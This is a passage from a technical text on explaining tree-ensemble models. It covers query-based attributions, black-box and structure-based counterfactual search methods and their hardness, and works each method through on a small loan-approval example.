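The exclusion seems unnecessary, because the crossing sum requires only a sum of step functions, and an average of trees is such a sum divided by the number of trees. Suppose one tree's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when income passes 50, and another's rises from 0.4 to 0.8 when the debt ratio falls below 30. The average rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and each feature gets exactly 0.2.

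Even a non-linear conversion at the end would do no harm, because if $f$ is flat between crossings, so is any function of $f$, and one can compare its values just before and after each crossing. Hentschel does this in an appendix to attribute changes in a model's loss. The only real obstacle is that a forest can return a probability of exactly 0 or 1, for which the logit is infinite, so the averaged probability is the safer output to explain. Merrill and colleagues list random forests among the models that GIG covers, and in one experiment they explain a forest of 100 extremely randomised trees.

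### Finding the crossings with queries alone

The crossing sum depends only on the model's outputs, so a user with access to the scores can compute it without seeing the trees. Hentschel describes a version that makes two passes:

1. Query the model at $M$ points along the path, including both ends. Wherever two neighbouring points have different outputs, there is at least one crossing between them.
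2. For each such interval, start from the point before the jump and move one feature at a time to its value at the point after the jump. The feature that reproduces the jump gets the credit.

With $M$ points, $p$ features and $Q$ intervals that contain a jump, the crossing sum takes $M + Qp$ queries. For the loan model, querying 11 points spaced 0.1 apart reveals jumps between 0.2 and 0.3, between 0.4 and 0.5, and between 0.6 and 0.7. Testing three features in each of these intervals takes 9 more queries, or 20 in total. Exact Shapley values take only 8 queries here, but with 20 features they take over a million, while the crossing sum takes 1,600 for 1,000 points and 30 jumps. If only one feature is responsible for a jump, a binary search over groups of features can find it in about $\log_2 p$ queries instead of $p$.

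The attributions add up to the correct total for any number of points, so checking completeness cannot show that the grid is too coarse. Suppose we query the loan model only at $t = 0$, 0.4, 0.8 and 1. Between 0.4 and 0.8 the score rises by 4, because both income and the debt ratio cross their thresholds. Starting from the applicant at 0.4, raising income alone adds 1 point and lowering the debt ratio alone adds nothing, so the algorithm as Hentschel states it gives income all 4 points. The correct split is 1 for income and 3 for the debt ratio.

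A simple safeguard is to compare the change from moving one feature with the jump across the whole interval. If moving the feature adds 1 point but the jump is 4, the interval contains more than one crossing, and one should divide it and query again. This check misses two jumps that cancel within an interval, because the outputs at both ends are then the same. Repeating the calculation with twice as many points will often reveal them.

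The first pass also shows whether an unknown model is piecewise constant, because a smooth model rarely repeats an output. However, a smooth model also looks stepped if its interface rounds the scores. The boundaries between the steps are then slanted, and reproducing a jump may require changing several features together.

### Estimating gradients from random queries

For a smooth model that can only be queried, finite differences can estimate the gradients for Integrated Gradients, but each point on the path requires one query per feature plus one. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, 20 points take 15,700 queries. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* proposes GEEX (gradient-estimation-based explanation), which instead changes all pixels at random in every query.

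Let $\varepsilon$ be normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each feature, and let $J(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \varepsilon)]$ be the average output around $x$. The density of $x + \varepsilon$ is a smooth function of $x$ even if $f$ is not. Differentiating the density instead of the model gives

$$\nabla J(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x + \varepsilon)\, \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2} \right].$$

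If the output tends to be high when the noise raises a feature, the estimated slope in that feature is positive. GEEX draws a new random position $t_k$ on the path for every query and computes

$$a_j = \frac{x_j - x'_j}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} f\big(x(t_k) + \varepsilon^{(k)}\big)\, \frac{\varepsilon^{(k)}_j}{\sigma^2}.$$

With random positions, the user doesn't have to divide the query budget between points on the path and queries at each point. Where the model is roughly linear, queries at neighbouring positions improve one another's estimates, and the paper proves that spreading them out is at least as precise as making them all at one suitable position.

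The estimate can be very noisy because its variance depends on the size of the model's output as well as on how much the output changes. If a credit score stays near 600, a feature moves 20 units along the path, and the sampling noise has a standard deviation of 10, the standard error after 5,000 queries is about 17 points. GEEX reduces the variance with mirrored samples, pairing each $\varepsilon$ with $-\varepsilon$ so that the constant part of the output cancels.

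What remains is noise from the other features, since every query changes all of them. In a linear model with coefficients $w_1, \dots, w_d$, one mirrored pair estimates $w_j$ with variance

$$w_j^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k^2 .$$

With 784 equally important pixels, 2,500 pairs give each slope a standard error of 56% of its true value. With 10,000 pixels, it is twice the true value. Real images are usually easier, because a few regions matter much more than the rest. For large images, GEEX also blurs the noise so that neighbouring pixels change together. This makes patterns easier to detect, but the estimate is no longer strictly a gradient, as the paper acknowledges.

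The experiments used 5,000 queries per explanation on networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs (ImageNet). The score is the average share of its confidence that the network loses as pixels are deleted in order of attribution, so higher is better. Deletion means replacing a pixel with its reference value, or with random noise in the last column.

| Method | Needs | Digits | Clothing | Photographs | Photographs, random noise |
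|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEEX | Queries | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| RISE | Queries | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| Estimated gradient, no path | Queries | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| Random order | – | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

GEEX outperformed the other query-only methods on all three datasets. On the small images it even slightly surpassed Integrated Gradients, which the paper attributes to GEEX's denser coverage of the path. On photographs it fell behind Integrated Gradients, though the gap narrowed with more queries. The path evidently matters, since without it the estimated gradient did worse than deleting pixels at random. All three classifiers were neural networks, so the results don't show how GEEX performs on trees.

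### Explaining a smoothed model

GEEX's formula also returns an answer for a step function, but the answer describes $J$, not $f$. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 when income reaches 50. The smoothed output is $\Phi\big((\text{income} - 50)/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. At an income of 40, the model's slope is zero, but the smoothed slope is about 0.024 when $\sigma = 10$ and about 0.0000007 when $\sigma = 2$. LIME's linear fit has the same slope when it samples with these widths. The estimated gradient at a single point therefore depends almost entirely on the noise the user chose.

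Integrating along a path makes the result less sensitive to that choice but does not remove the problem. The next table shows the attribution to income along a path from 40 to 60, where the model's output changes by exactly 1.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Attribution with unlimited queries | Standard error with 2,500 mirrored pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

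Wide noise makes the estimate precise but biased. Narrowing the noise removes the bias, but the estimate becomes less precise because fewer queries land close enough to the threshold to be informative.

*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* states that GEEX is complete, meaning that the sum of its attributions converges to $f(x) - f(x')$. The proof assumes a differentiable model, which excludes trees, and its conclusion that the estimate converges to the gradient of $f$ itself is false for some smooth models. It holds for linear and quadratic functions, but for $f(x) = x^3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the gradient at 0 is 0, while the estimate converges to 3. Given enough queries, the attributions add up to $J(x) - J(x')$, the change in the smoothed output.

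For the loan model, this changes both the ranking and the total. The values in the table assume unlimited queries, with equal noise on income and the debt ratio and a tenth as much on years.

| Noise | Income | Debt ratio | Years | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (years: 1) | 1.52 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 3.28 |
| 2 (years: 0.2) | 1.48 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 4.98 |
| None (crossing sum) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The entries are rounded. With wide noise, income ranks first, and the attributions sum to 1.72 points less than the actual 5-point difference between the two scores. A user who compares the sum with that difference will notice the gap, but more queries will not close it.

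Smoothing can still be a reasonable way to see the general trend of a tree ensemble, because it averages over many small jumps whose exact positions depend on chance details of the training data. It is a poor choice for explaining a refusal, because an applicant with an income of 49 gets no partial credit for being close to 50. The noise also creates unrealistic inputs. With a standard deviation of 1 for years in the job, about one in six queries near the refused applicant has a negative number of years.

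## Finding counterfactuals with queries alone

A refused applicant who wants to know what changes would get them accepted needs a counterfactual rather than an attribution. Without gradients, a search method can find one by changing the input and querying the model on each changed version. The hard parts are staying close to the original input and keeping the number of queries low.

### Why gradient descent stalls

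Wachter and colleagues turn the requirement that the counterfactual reach the desired result into a penalty:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $x'$ is again the changed input, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much it costs to miss the desired output $y'$. The algorithm minimises the expression by gradient descent, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$.

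The gradient that guides each step is

$$2\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)\,\nabla f(x') + \nabla_{x'}\, d(x, x').$$

If the model is piecewise constant, $\nabla f$ is zero and the first term vanishes, however large $\lambda$ is. The second term pulls the search back to the original input, so a search that starts at the refused loan applicant stays there. One that starts at an approved applicant moves towards the refused one and crosses the approval boundary without slowing down, because the gradient contains no information about the boundary. A program that queried the model at every step and saved the last approved point would still get a usable counterfactual.

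### Near or sparse

The distance $d$ combines changes measured in different units, such as money, percentage points and years, so it needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median, and add up the results. A change then counts as large if it is large compared with how much that feature varies between real people.

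For the loan model, we use a scale of 20 for every feature and consider only whole thousands and whole percentages. The two counterfactuals found earlier for the refused applicant (income 40, debt ratio 40, 1 year in the job) then have these distances:

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio 4 | 1 | 36/20 = 1.8 |
| Income 50 and debt ratio 29 | 2 | 10/20 + 11/20 = 1.05 |

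Sparsity favours the first counterfactual and proximity the second. Adding a penalty for each changed feature combines the two criteria. The pair of changes wins if the penalty is below 0.75, and the single change wins if it is above.

The result also depends on the scale. If incomes varied so little that their scale was below 8, raising income by 10 would add more than 1.25 to the distance, and the single change would also be the nearer one.

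### Fixed features, directions and categories

A counterfactual is of little use to an applicant who cannot carry it out. *GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021) lets an analyst write constraints in a small rule language. Some rules fix a feature (gender stays the same) or restrict its direction (age can only rise). Others link features (a higher degree must also add four years to the applicant's age). The analyst can also group features, such as education and income, so that the search uses only combinations of values that occur in the data. Grouping the one-hot columns of a categorical feature ensures that exactly one of them is 1.

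Without such rules, a search easily produces impossible feature values. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, coded as 0 or 1. Some counterfactuals changed race to 0.3 or −0.4. They fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the counterfactual closer to the original input. This works for one feature, but ten features with two values each would need 1,024 runs.

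The search should apply the constraints itself, because filtering its results afterwards can discard all of them. For example, if our applicant cannot get his debt ratio below 10, a search for the sparsest counterfactual still changes only his debt ratio, to 4. The filter rejects that result, even though a permitted change to both his income and his debt ratio would have worked.

### Bisection towards the boundary

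If the interface returns only labels, the simplest procedure needs one input that already has the desired label, such as the record of a past customer who got the loan.

1. Query the midpoint between the refused and the approved input.
2. If the midpoint is approved, it replaces the approved input. Otherwise it replaces the refused one.
3. Stop when the two inputs are closer than a chosen tolerance, and return the approved one.

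Each query halves the gap, so ten queries shrink it to about a thousandth. Between our refused applicant and the approved one (income 60, debt ratio 25, 5 years in the job), the decision changes at income 53.3, debt ratio 30 and 3.7 years in the job. This point is 1.3 away from the refused applicant and differs from it in all three features.

Two more steps improve the counterfactual. The first resets each feature to its original value and keeps the change if the applicant is still approved. Years can return to 1, but income and the debt ratio cannot return to 40. The second step bisects each remaining feature separately, which lowers income to 50 and leaves the debt ratio just under 30. After about 33 queries, the result matches the nearer counterfactual in the table, apart from rounding.

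Bisection always finds an approved point within the tolerance of some boundary, but that boundary may not be the nearest. A line can cross several boundaries, and the procedure finds only one. The result also depends on the approved applicant it starts from. Starting from one with income 45 and a debt ratio of 3, the same steps lead to the counterfactual that changes only the debt ratio.

### Growing a sphere of samples

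Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, address the case where the user has no data and only one input to explain. Their algorithm, Growing Spheres, samples in all directions until the label changes:

1. Draw $n$ random points from a ball of radius $\eta$ around the input and query them.
2. If any has a different label, halve $\eta$ and draw again, until the ball contains none.
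3. Move outwards through shells of thickness $\eta$, drawing $n$ points in each, until a point with a different label appears.
4. Take the nearest such point and restore its features to their original values, smallest change first. Stop at the first restoration that undoes the new label.

The result is valid but is not guaranteed to be the nearest counterfactual, because the samples in a shell can miss a small region of the other class. In the loan model, the nearest boundary point is 0.71 away in a straight line. With shells 0.1 thick and 1,000 points in each, the search needs about 8,000 queries. With the settings in Laugel and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 points per shell and a first radius of 0.001, it would need about seven million.

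Random points change the label less often when the model has many features. Suppose one feature out of 58 decides the label. Among random points twice as far from the input as that feature's threshold, only about one in 36,000 lies beyond the threshold. Restoring features to their original values is also essential with this many features, because a random point changes all of them. Laugel and colleagues explained a random forest that predicts from 58 features whether a news article will be popular. For 80% of the 11,893 test articles, the final counterfactual changed at most nine features, and none changed more than 17.

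The restoring step can still leave irrelevant changes. If the search returned an applicant with income 51, a debt ratio of 28 and 14 years in the job, income would have the smallest scaled change. Restoring it leads to a refusal, so the algorithm stops and keeps the 13 extra years, which never affect the decision. Trying to restore the remaining features too removes this error and takes at most one query per feature.

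### Borrowing values from a real case

With training data, the search can start from the knowledge that certain inputs do get the desired result. Google's What-If Tool simply returns the nearest such case, which often differs from the original in many features. Brughmans and Martens developed NICE (nearest instance counterfactual explanations) to reduce these differences. *NICE* (2021) describes a search that moves from the explained input towards a real neighbour:

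1. Find the nearest training case that the model assigns to the other class and whose true label agrees. For a numerical feature, the distance is the difference divided by the feature's range. For a categorical one, it is 0 or 1.
2. Copy one feature value from this neighbour into the explained input, trying each feature that differs.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest reward, which measures sparsity, proximity or plausibility, depending on the user's choice.
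4. If that candidate has the desired result, return it. Otherwise copy another value into it.

NICE always finds a counterfactual if a suitable neighbour exists, because in the worst case it copies every value and reaches the neighbour itself. With $d$ features, the search takes at most $d(d+1)/2$ queries, plus the predictions for the training cases.

NICE can still change more than necessary. Suppose the reward is the rise in score and the neighbour is our approved applicant. In the first round, raising income to 60 or years to 5 increases the score by 1 point, while lowering the debt ratio has no effect. If the tie is broken in favour of income, NICE changes the debt ratio next and stops with two changes at a distance of 1.75. If it is broken in favour of years, all three changes are required. Such ties are common when a model's output moves in jumps.

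Both results also change the features more than necessary, because NICE can only use the neighbour's values. Bisecting income and the debt ratio afterwards would reduce the distance to about 1. The stopping rule can also miss a valid candidate. According to *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes an R package of that name, the search checks only the candidate with the highest reward, and another candidate in the same round may already have the desired result.

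### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm keeps many candidates at once and needs no neighbour. GeCo, Schleich and Zhang's system, works as follows:

1. Start with copies of the original input, each with a small change.
2. Create new candidates by mutation (changing another feature to a value that occurs in the data) and by crossover (combining the changes of two candidates). Apply the constraints to all of them.
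3. Query the model and keep the best candidates, with a preference for few changes.
4. Stop when the best $k$ candidates all get the desired result and none of them is new in this round.

Crossover helps when two changes work only together. Neither raising income to 50 nor lowering the debt ratio to 29 gets our applicant the loan alone, but a candidate that inherits both changes is approved. However, lowering the debt ratio alone does not raise the score, so a candidate with only that change may drop out before it can pass the change on. The stopping rule ensures that the $k$ results are valid but not that they are the nearest.

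GeCo examines thousands of candidates per explanation. Schleich and Zhang made it up to five times faster, partly by simplifying the model for candidates that change the same features. This simplification requires the model's code, so it does not help someone who can only query the model.

DiCE (diverse counterfactual explanations), by Mothilal and colleagues, originally used gradient descent to minimise a loss that combines the desired result, the distance to the original and the diversity of the returned set. The software can also find counterfactuals without gradients, by minimising this loss with a genetic algorithm, sampling changes at random or looking up nearby training cases.

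A combined loss requires weights, and we saw that the advice to our applicant reverses when the penalty crosses 0.75. MOC (multi-objective counterfactuals), by Dandl and colleagues, avoids weights by keeping its objectives separate. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) describes four: the gap to the desired prediction, the distance to the original, the number of changed features and the distance to real data. A modified version of NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for several objectives, first keeps candidates that no other candidate beats on every objective, then prefers those in less crowded regions. The search usually stops after a set number of rounds and returns the best set found by then.

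Comparisons of these methods on tree models are scarce. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets. No method was best on every criterion, and DiCE's counterfactuals were among the sparsest. But the explained models were linear models and neural networks, and the benchmark did not include Growing Spheres, NICE, GeCo or MOC.

### What "Pareto-optimal" can mean for a black box

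A counterfactual is *Pareto-optimal* if no other counterfactual is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If the objectives are distance and number of changes, both loan counterfactuals are Pareto-optimal. The two-feature result from NICE is not, because the pair from the table also changes two features and is nearer.

With queries alone, nobody can prove this over all possible inputs, since an input that the search never tried might be better. A proof requires a finite list of candidates and a valid reason for skipping any of them. (Exact solvers can cover all inputs, but they need the model's structure.)

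de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, search such a list for any type of model. They define a grid of permitted values for each feature and go through the features one at a time, trying smaller changes before larger ones. The search skips a branch, meaning all the ways of completing a partly changed input, in any of these cases:

- It changes more features than the user allows.
- A counterfactual found earlier is at least as good on every objective.
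- An outlier detector rejects every completion as unrealistic.
- No completion can reach the required score.

The second rule is safe because further changes never reduce the distance or the number of changes. The last rule needs an upper limit on the scores in the branch. An earlier algorithm, MAPOCAM, obtains this limit from the structure of a tree ensemble or from *monotonicity*, which means that raising a given feature always moves the score in the same direction, if at all. P2CE instead estimates it from Shapley values:

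$$f(x) + \sum_{i \in O} \big[\bar\phi_i - \phi_i(x)\big].$$

Here $O$ is the set of features that the search can still change, $\phi_i(x)$ is feature $i$'s attribution for the original input, and $\bar\phi_i$ is its highest attribution in a large dataset. The formula assumes that the other features' attributions stay the same. The full derivation includes a residual term for their change, but computing it would require knowing the best completion. De Oliveira and colleagues argue that the residual is small because nearby inputs tend to have similar attributions.

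That argument is weak for a model whose output jumps. Suppose a model gives 4 points if income and debt ratio both pass their thresholds and 0 otherwise, and approval requires 4 points. In the reference data, half of the applicants pass each threshold, independently of the other. For an applicant who fails both, the debt ratio's attribution is −0.5, and its highest attribution in the data is 1.5. Once the search has raised income, the estimated limit is $0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2$ points. (It is 3 if we use the attributions of the partly changed applicant instead.) As written, the algorithm would skip this branch, although lowering the debt ratio now yields all 4 points. Every counterfactual for this applicant requires both changes, so the algorithm would miss them all.

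De Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the Shapley values can mislead the search, but their experiments suggest that the loss is often small. They explained 50 rejected cases per dataset for boosted trees (LightGBM) and a neural network. The objectives were average change, largest change and number of changes. Hypervolume measures quality as the share of the space of possible trade-offs that the returned set covers, so higher is better. Each cell lists values for P2CE, MAPOCAM and DiCE's genetic mode, in that order.

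| Dataset and model | Hypervolume | Outliers (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, trees | 0.52 / 0.53 / 0.31 | 4 / 4 / 20 | 0.93 / 2.23 / 0.18 |
| Taiwan credit, trees | 0.64 / 0.65 / 0.41 | 6 / 13 / 83 | 0.48 / 8.0 / 1.0 |
| US census income, trees | 0.48 / 0.58 / 0.35 | 1 / 14 / 90 | 0.94 / 0.91 / 0.17 |
| German credit, network | 0.44 / 0.45 / 0.24 | 5 / 14 / 20 | 9.32 / 49.62 / 0.23 |
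| Taiwan credit, network | 0.39 / 0.41 / 0.27 | 1 / 11 / 93 | 0.81 / 118.51 / 0.28 |
| US census income, network | 0.40 / 0.42 / 0.27 | 11 / 58 / 87 | 2.34 / 6.24 / 0.19 |

P2CE came close to MAPOCAM's hypervolume on five of the six tasks, with fewer outliers on all but one, where they tied. It was also much faster on the Taiwan data. Some of the difference in hypervolume comes from the outlier filter, which removes solutions that MAPOCAM may keep. The comparison with DiCE is less informative, since DiCE returned only four counterfactuals per person and optimises a different goal.

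This speed does not carry over to a model that can only be queried. P2CE computed Shapley values with TreeSHAP for the trees and, for the network, with a method that uses its internals. With queries alone, P2CE would have to estimate these values for a large dataset, using a method such as KernelSHAP, before it could start searching. The experiments report running time in seconds, not the number of queries.

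One published example also shows why constraints matter. For a person working 30 hours a week, DiCE twice suggested working 97 hours. P2CE's three suggestions were more realistic, but all included getting married, because the experiment allowed marital status to change.

### Returning several counterfactuals

A single counterfactual may require something the applicant cannot do, so it is often better to offer several. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, note that few methods return several counterfactuals without requiring a differentiable model. They use the 100 nearest neighbours as a simple substitute. That number works for calculations but is far too many for a letter to a customer, and they see no consensus on how to reduce the set.

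The $k$ nearest counterfactuals tend to be near-copies of each other. For our applicant, the nearest is income 50 with a debt ratio of 29, and the next two are income 51 with a ratio of 29 and income 50 with a ratio of 28. The Pareto-optimal set for distance and number of changes contains the two counterfactuals from the table, which give the applicant a real choice. One can also repeat the bisection from several approved customers and remove duplicates.

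One can also repeat the search with a different feature fixed each time. If income stays at 40, the search finds the debt ratio of 4. If the debt ratio stays at 40, no counterfactual exists, so the applicant has to lower his debt ratio whatever else he changes. A failed search does not normally prove that no counterfactual exists. But if the model is monotone, a single query with the best possible values of all the other features shows whether one exists.

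Using several counterfactuals also guards against wrongly concluding that a decision ignores a feature. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race and those for white students did not. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes race shows that the decision depends on it, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that the decision is independent of race.

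### How query counts grow with the number of features

Without any assumption about the model, a search might have to try nearly every combination of values, because the model could approve exactly one. Eight features with 10 values each already allow 100 million combinations. Limiting the search to at most three changes leaves 43,164 candidates. Checking them all is feasible if the model runs quickly, and it guarantees finding a counterfactual within that limit if the grid contains one. The table compares the procedures for 20 features.

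| Procedure | Queries with 20 features |
|---|---|
| Bisection, restoring, then bisecting three remaining features | About 60 |
| NICE | At most 210, plus the training cases |
| Ball search in a monotone model, up to three changes | At most 1,350 |
| GeCo | Thousands |
| Growing Spheres with 10,000 points | 10,000 per shell |
| Every grid point with up to three changes | 846,630 |

Ball search tries every change to one feature, then every change to two, and so on until the result changes. In a monotone model, it only has to query each feature's most favourable value. For our applicant, three queries are enough, because a debt ratio of 0 gets the loan. Bisection then raises the ratio to just under 5. The first counterfactual it finds is guaranteed to change the fewest possible features, though it may not be the nearest one. With 100 features, trying changes to up to three features can take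 166,750 queries.

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals*, prove that one can do much better for monotone models. If the sparsest counterfactual changes $\Delta$ features, ball search needs on the order of $d^{\,O(\Delta)}$ queries, while their algorithm needs

$$S^{\,O(\Delta)} \cdot \log d.$$

The *sensitivity* $S$ is the number of features that could each change the result alone, at the input where this number is largest. It is often far smaller than $d$.

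The logarithm comes from repeated halving. Suppose only one of 1,024 features matters. Setting half of them to their most favourable values shows which half contains the important one, so repeating this finds it in ten queries, while changing features one at a time can take over a thousand. Because the model is monotone, the other changes in the group cannot hide the important feature's effect.

For counterfactuals with several changes, the algorithm treats the model as one large decision tree. Changing a single feature that the tree does not test on the input's path cannot change the result, so the algorithm uses queries to work out only that path and the paths close to it. Blanc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Their result is theoretical, and the notation hides constants that could be large. It also requires the user to know that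 the model is monotone. Queries can disprove this, but confirming it with queries would require trying every input.

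## Computing counterfactuals from the structure of tree ensembles

Someone who can read the trees of an ensemble knows every threshold at which the output can change, and so doesn't need queries to find the decision boundary. The thresholds divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with a constant prediction. The nearest counterfactual is the point closest to the original input in any region with the desired prediction.

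### The regions of the loan model

The loan model splits income at 50, the debt ratio at 5 and 30, and years in the job at 2. Two income bands, three debt-ratio bands and two bands for years make 12 regions, and the model approves six of them. We can find the nearest point of a region by leaving each feature that is already in the right band unchanged and moving the others to the closest edge of theirs.

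The table shows this for the refused applicant (income 40, debt ratio 40, 1 year in the job). As before, it divides each change by 20 and uses whole numbers.

| Income | Debt ratio | Years | Score | Nearest point | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | 5 to below 30 | Below 2 | 4 | 50, 29, 1 | 1.05 |
| At least 50 | 5 to below 30 | At least 2 | 5 | 50, 29, 2 | 1.10 |
| Below 50 | Below 5 | Below 2 | 4 | 40, 4, 1 | 1.80 |
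| Below 50 | Below 5 | At least 2 | 5 | 40, 4, 2 | 1.85 |
| At least 50 | Below 5 | Below 2 | 8 | 50, 4, 1 | 2.30 |
| At least 50 | Below 5 | At least 2 | 9 | 50, 4, 2 | 2.35 |

The first row is the counterfactual that bisection found earlier. The table covers every input that the model approves, so we know that no nearer counterfactual exists.

### Why enumeration fails for large ensembles

A feature with $k_j$ thresholds has $k_j + 1$ bands, so the number of regions can reach

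$$\prod_{j=1}^{d} (k_j + 1).$$

Ten features with 50 thresholds each give about $10^{17}$ regions, too many to check individually. A single tree avoids this problem because one can check each of its leaves. An ensemble's output depends on the combination of leaves that the input reaches across all the trees.

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, review known results on the difficulty of this problem. For a single decision tree, an algorithm can find the nearest counterfactual in polynomial time. For sums of trees, the problem is NP-hard, a result they credit to Cui and colleagues (2015), so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

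Finding any input that a tree ensemble approves can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on yes-or-no features, each of the form "at least one of these three features must have its specified value". A tree with four leaves can check one condition and return 1 if the input meets it. If approval requires a 1 from every tree, an approved input must meet every condition, so finding one solves the 3-SAT problem. Numerical features do not make this easier, since a numerical feature with one threshold behaves like a yes-or-no feature.

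Artelt and colleagues also prove that the penalised objective of Wachter and colleagues is hard to approximate in the worst case for averages of trees with binary features. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of the optimum, where $n$ is the total number of nodes and $p$ is any polynomial.

The theorem is less discouraging for a lender who can use an approved applicant on file as a counterfactual. If distance is the number of yes-or-no features changed, every valid counterfactual is between 1 and $d$ changes away, so even the farthest is at most $d$ times as far away as the nearest. The exponential factor can arise because the penalised objective also covers inputs that do not produce the desired result.

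### Feature tweaking

Tolomei and colleagues proposed feature tweaking in 2017. It looks for a counterfactual in one tree at a time:

1. In each tree, list the leaves that predict the desired class.
2. For each such leaf, move the features just far enough past the thresholds on its path, by a margin $\varepsilon$, for the input to reach it.
3. Run each changed input through the whole ensemble and keep the nearest one that gets the desired result.

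The number of candidates is at most the number of leaves, so the method avoids the rapid growth in the number of regions. With a single tree, it amounts to checking every leaf.

With several trees, the method can miss every solution. Suppose the lender raises the approval threshold in the loan model from 4 points to 5. The leaves hold points instead of classes, so we count a leaf as favourable if it has more points than the applicant's current leaf.

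| Target leaf | Changed input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1, 4 points | 50, 29, 1 | 4 |
| Tree 1, 1 point | 50, 40, 1 | 1 |
| Tree 2, 1 point | 40, 40, 2 | 1 |
| Tree 3, 4 points | 40, 4, 1 | 4 |

All four candidates fail, but an applicant with income 50, a debt ratio of 29 and 2 years in the job scores 5 points and gets the loan. Feature tweaking does not generate this input because doing so requires combining the paths of two trees.

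### FOCUS: descending a smoothed copy of the trees

FOCUS, the method of Lucic, Oosterhuis, Haned and de Rijke, makes gradient descent possible by smoothing the splits. It replaces the test $x_j > \theta$ with the sigmoid

$$s(x_j - \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sigma (x_j - \theta)}}$$

and the test $x_j \le \theta$ with $s(\theta - x_j)$. An input then reaches every leaf to some degree, which is the product of the sigmoids along the leaf's path. The smoothed tree $\tilde T_m$ averages its leaves' class probabilities, weighted by these degrees. A softmax replaces the choice of the winning class:

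$$\tilde M(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\tau \sum_m w_m \tilde T_m(y \mid x)\big)}{\sum_{c} \exp\big(\tau \sum_m w_m \tilde T_m(c \mid x)\big)},$$

where $w_m$ is the weight of tree $m$. As $\sigma$ and $\tau$ grow, the smoothed model approaches the original.

The search changes the input $x'$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathbb{1}\big[M(x') = y\big] \cdot \tilde M(y \mid x') + \beta\, d(x, x').$$

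Here $y$ is the class the applicant wants to leave and $M$ is the original ensemble. The bracket is 1 while the original trees predict $y$. Once they predict another class, the first term disappears and the search only reduces the distance, until the trees predict $y$ again. The search uses the smoothed model to find a direction, but an input counts as a counterfactual only if the original trees predict a class other than $y$.

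Choosing the steepness $\sigma$ involves a trade-off. The next table gives the value and slopes of the loan model's smoothed score, computed without the softmax, at the refused applicant, whose true score is 0.

| Steepness | Smoothed score | Slope for income | Slope for debt ratio | Slope for years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.036 | −0.027 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.003 | −0.00007 | 0.12 |
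| 2 | 0.12 | 0.000000004 | Practically 0 | 0.21 |

At a steepness of 2, the smoothed score is close to the true one, but only years in the job has a noticeable slope, because its threshold is one unit away. The search would begin by changing a feature that never affects the decision. At a steepness of 0.1, both useful features have a slope, but the smoothed model can be badly wrong. It gives 4.2 points to an applicant with income 49, a debt ratio of 6 and 1 year in the job, whose true score is 0. Scaling the features to a common range, as Lucic and colleagues do, makes it easier to find one steepness that suits them all.

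FOCUS was tested on data about wine quality, credit risk (HELOC), reoffending (COMPAS) and online shopping, with 6 to 23 numerical features. The models were single trees, random forests of 500 trees, and AdaBoost ensembles, some of which had 100 trees. The ensembles whose sizes are reported had depths of 4 or 8. Each search ran for 1,000 iterations. The table gives the mean Euclidean distance, first for feature tweaking and then for FOCUS.

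| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.269 / 0.268 | 0.174 / 0.188 | 0.267* / 0.188 |
| Credit risk | 0.120 / 0.133 | 0.210 / 0.186 | 0.185 / 0.136 |
| Reoffending | 0.082 / 0.092 | 0.075 / 0.079 | 0.081 / 0.076 |
| Shopping | 0.119 / 0.142 | 0.028 / 0.025 | 0.126* / 0.028 |

(An asterisk means that feature tweaking failed for some inputs.)

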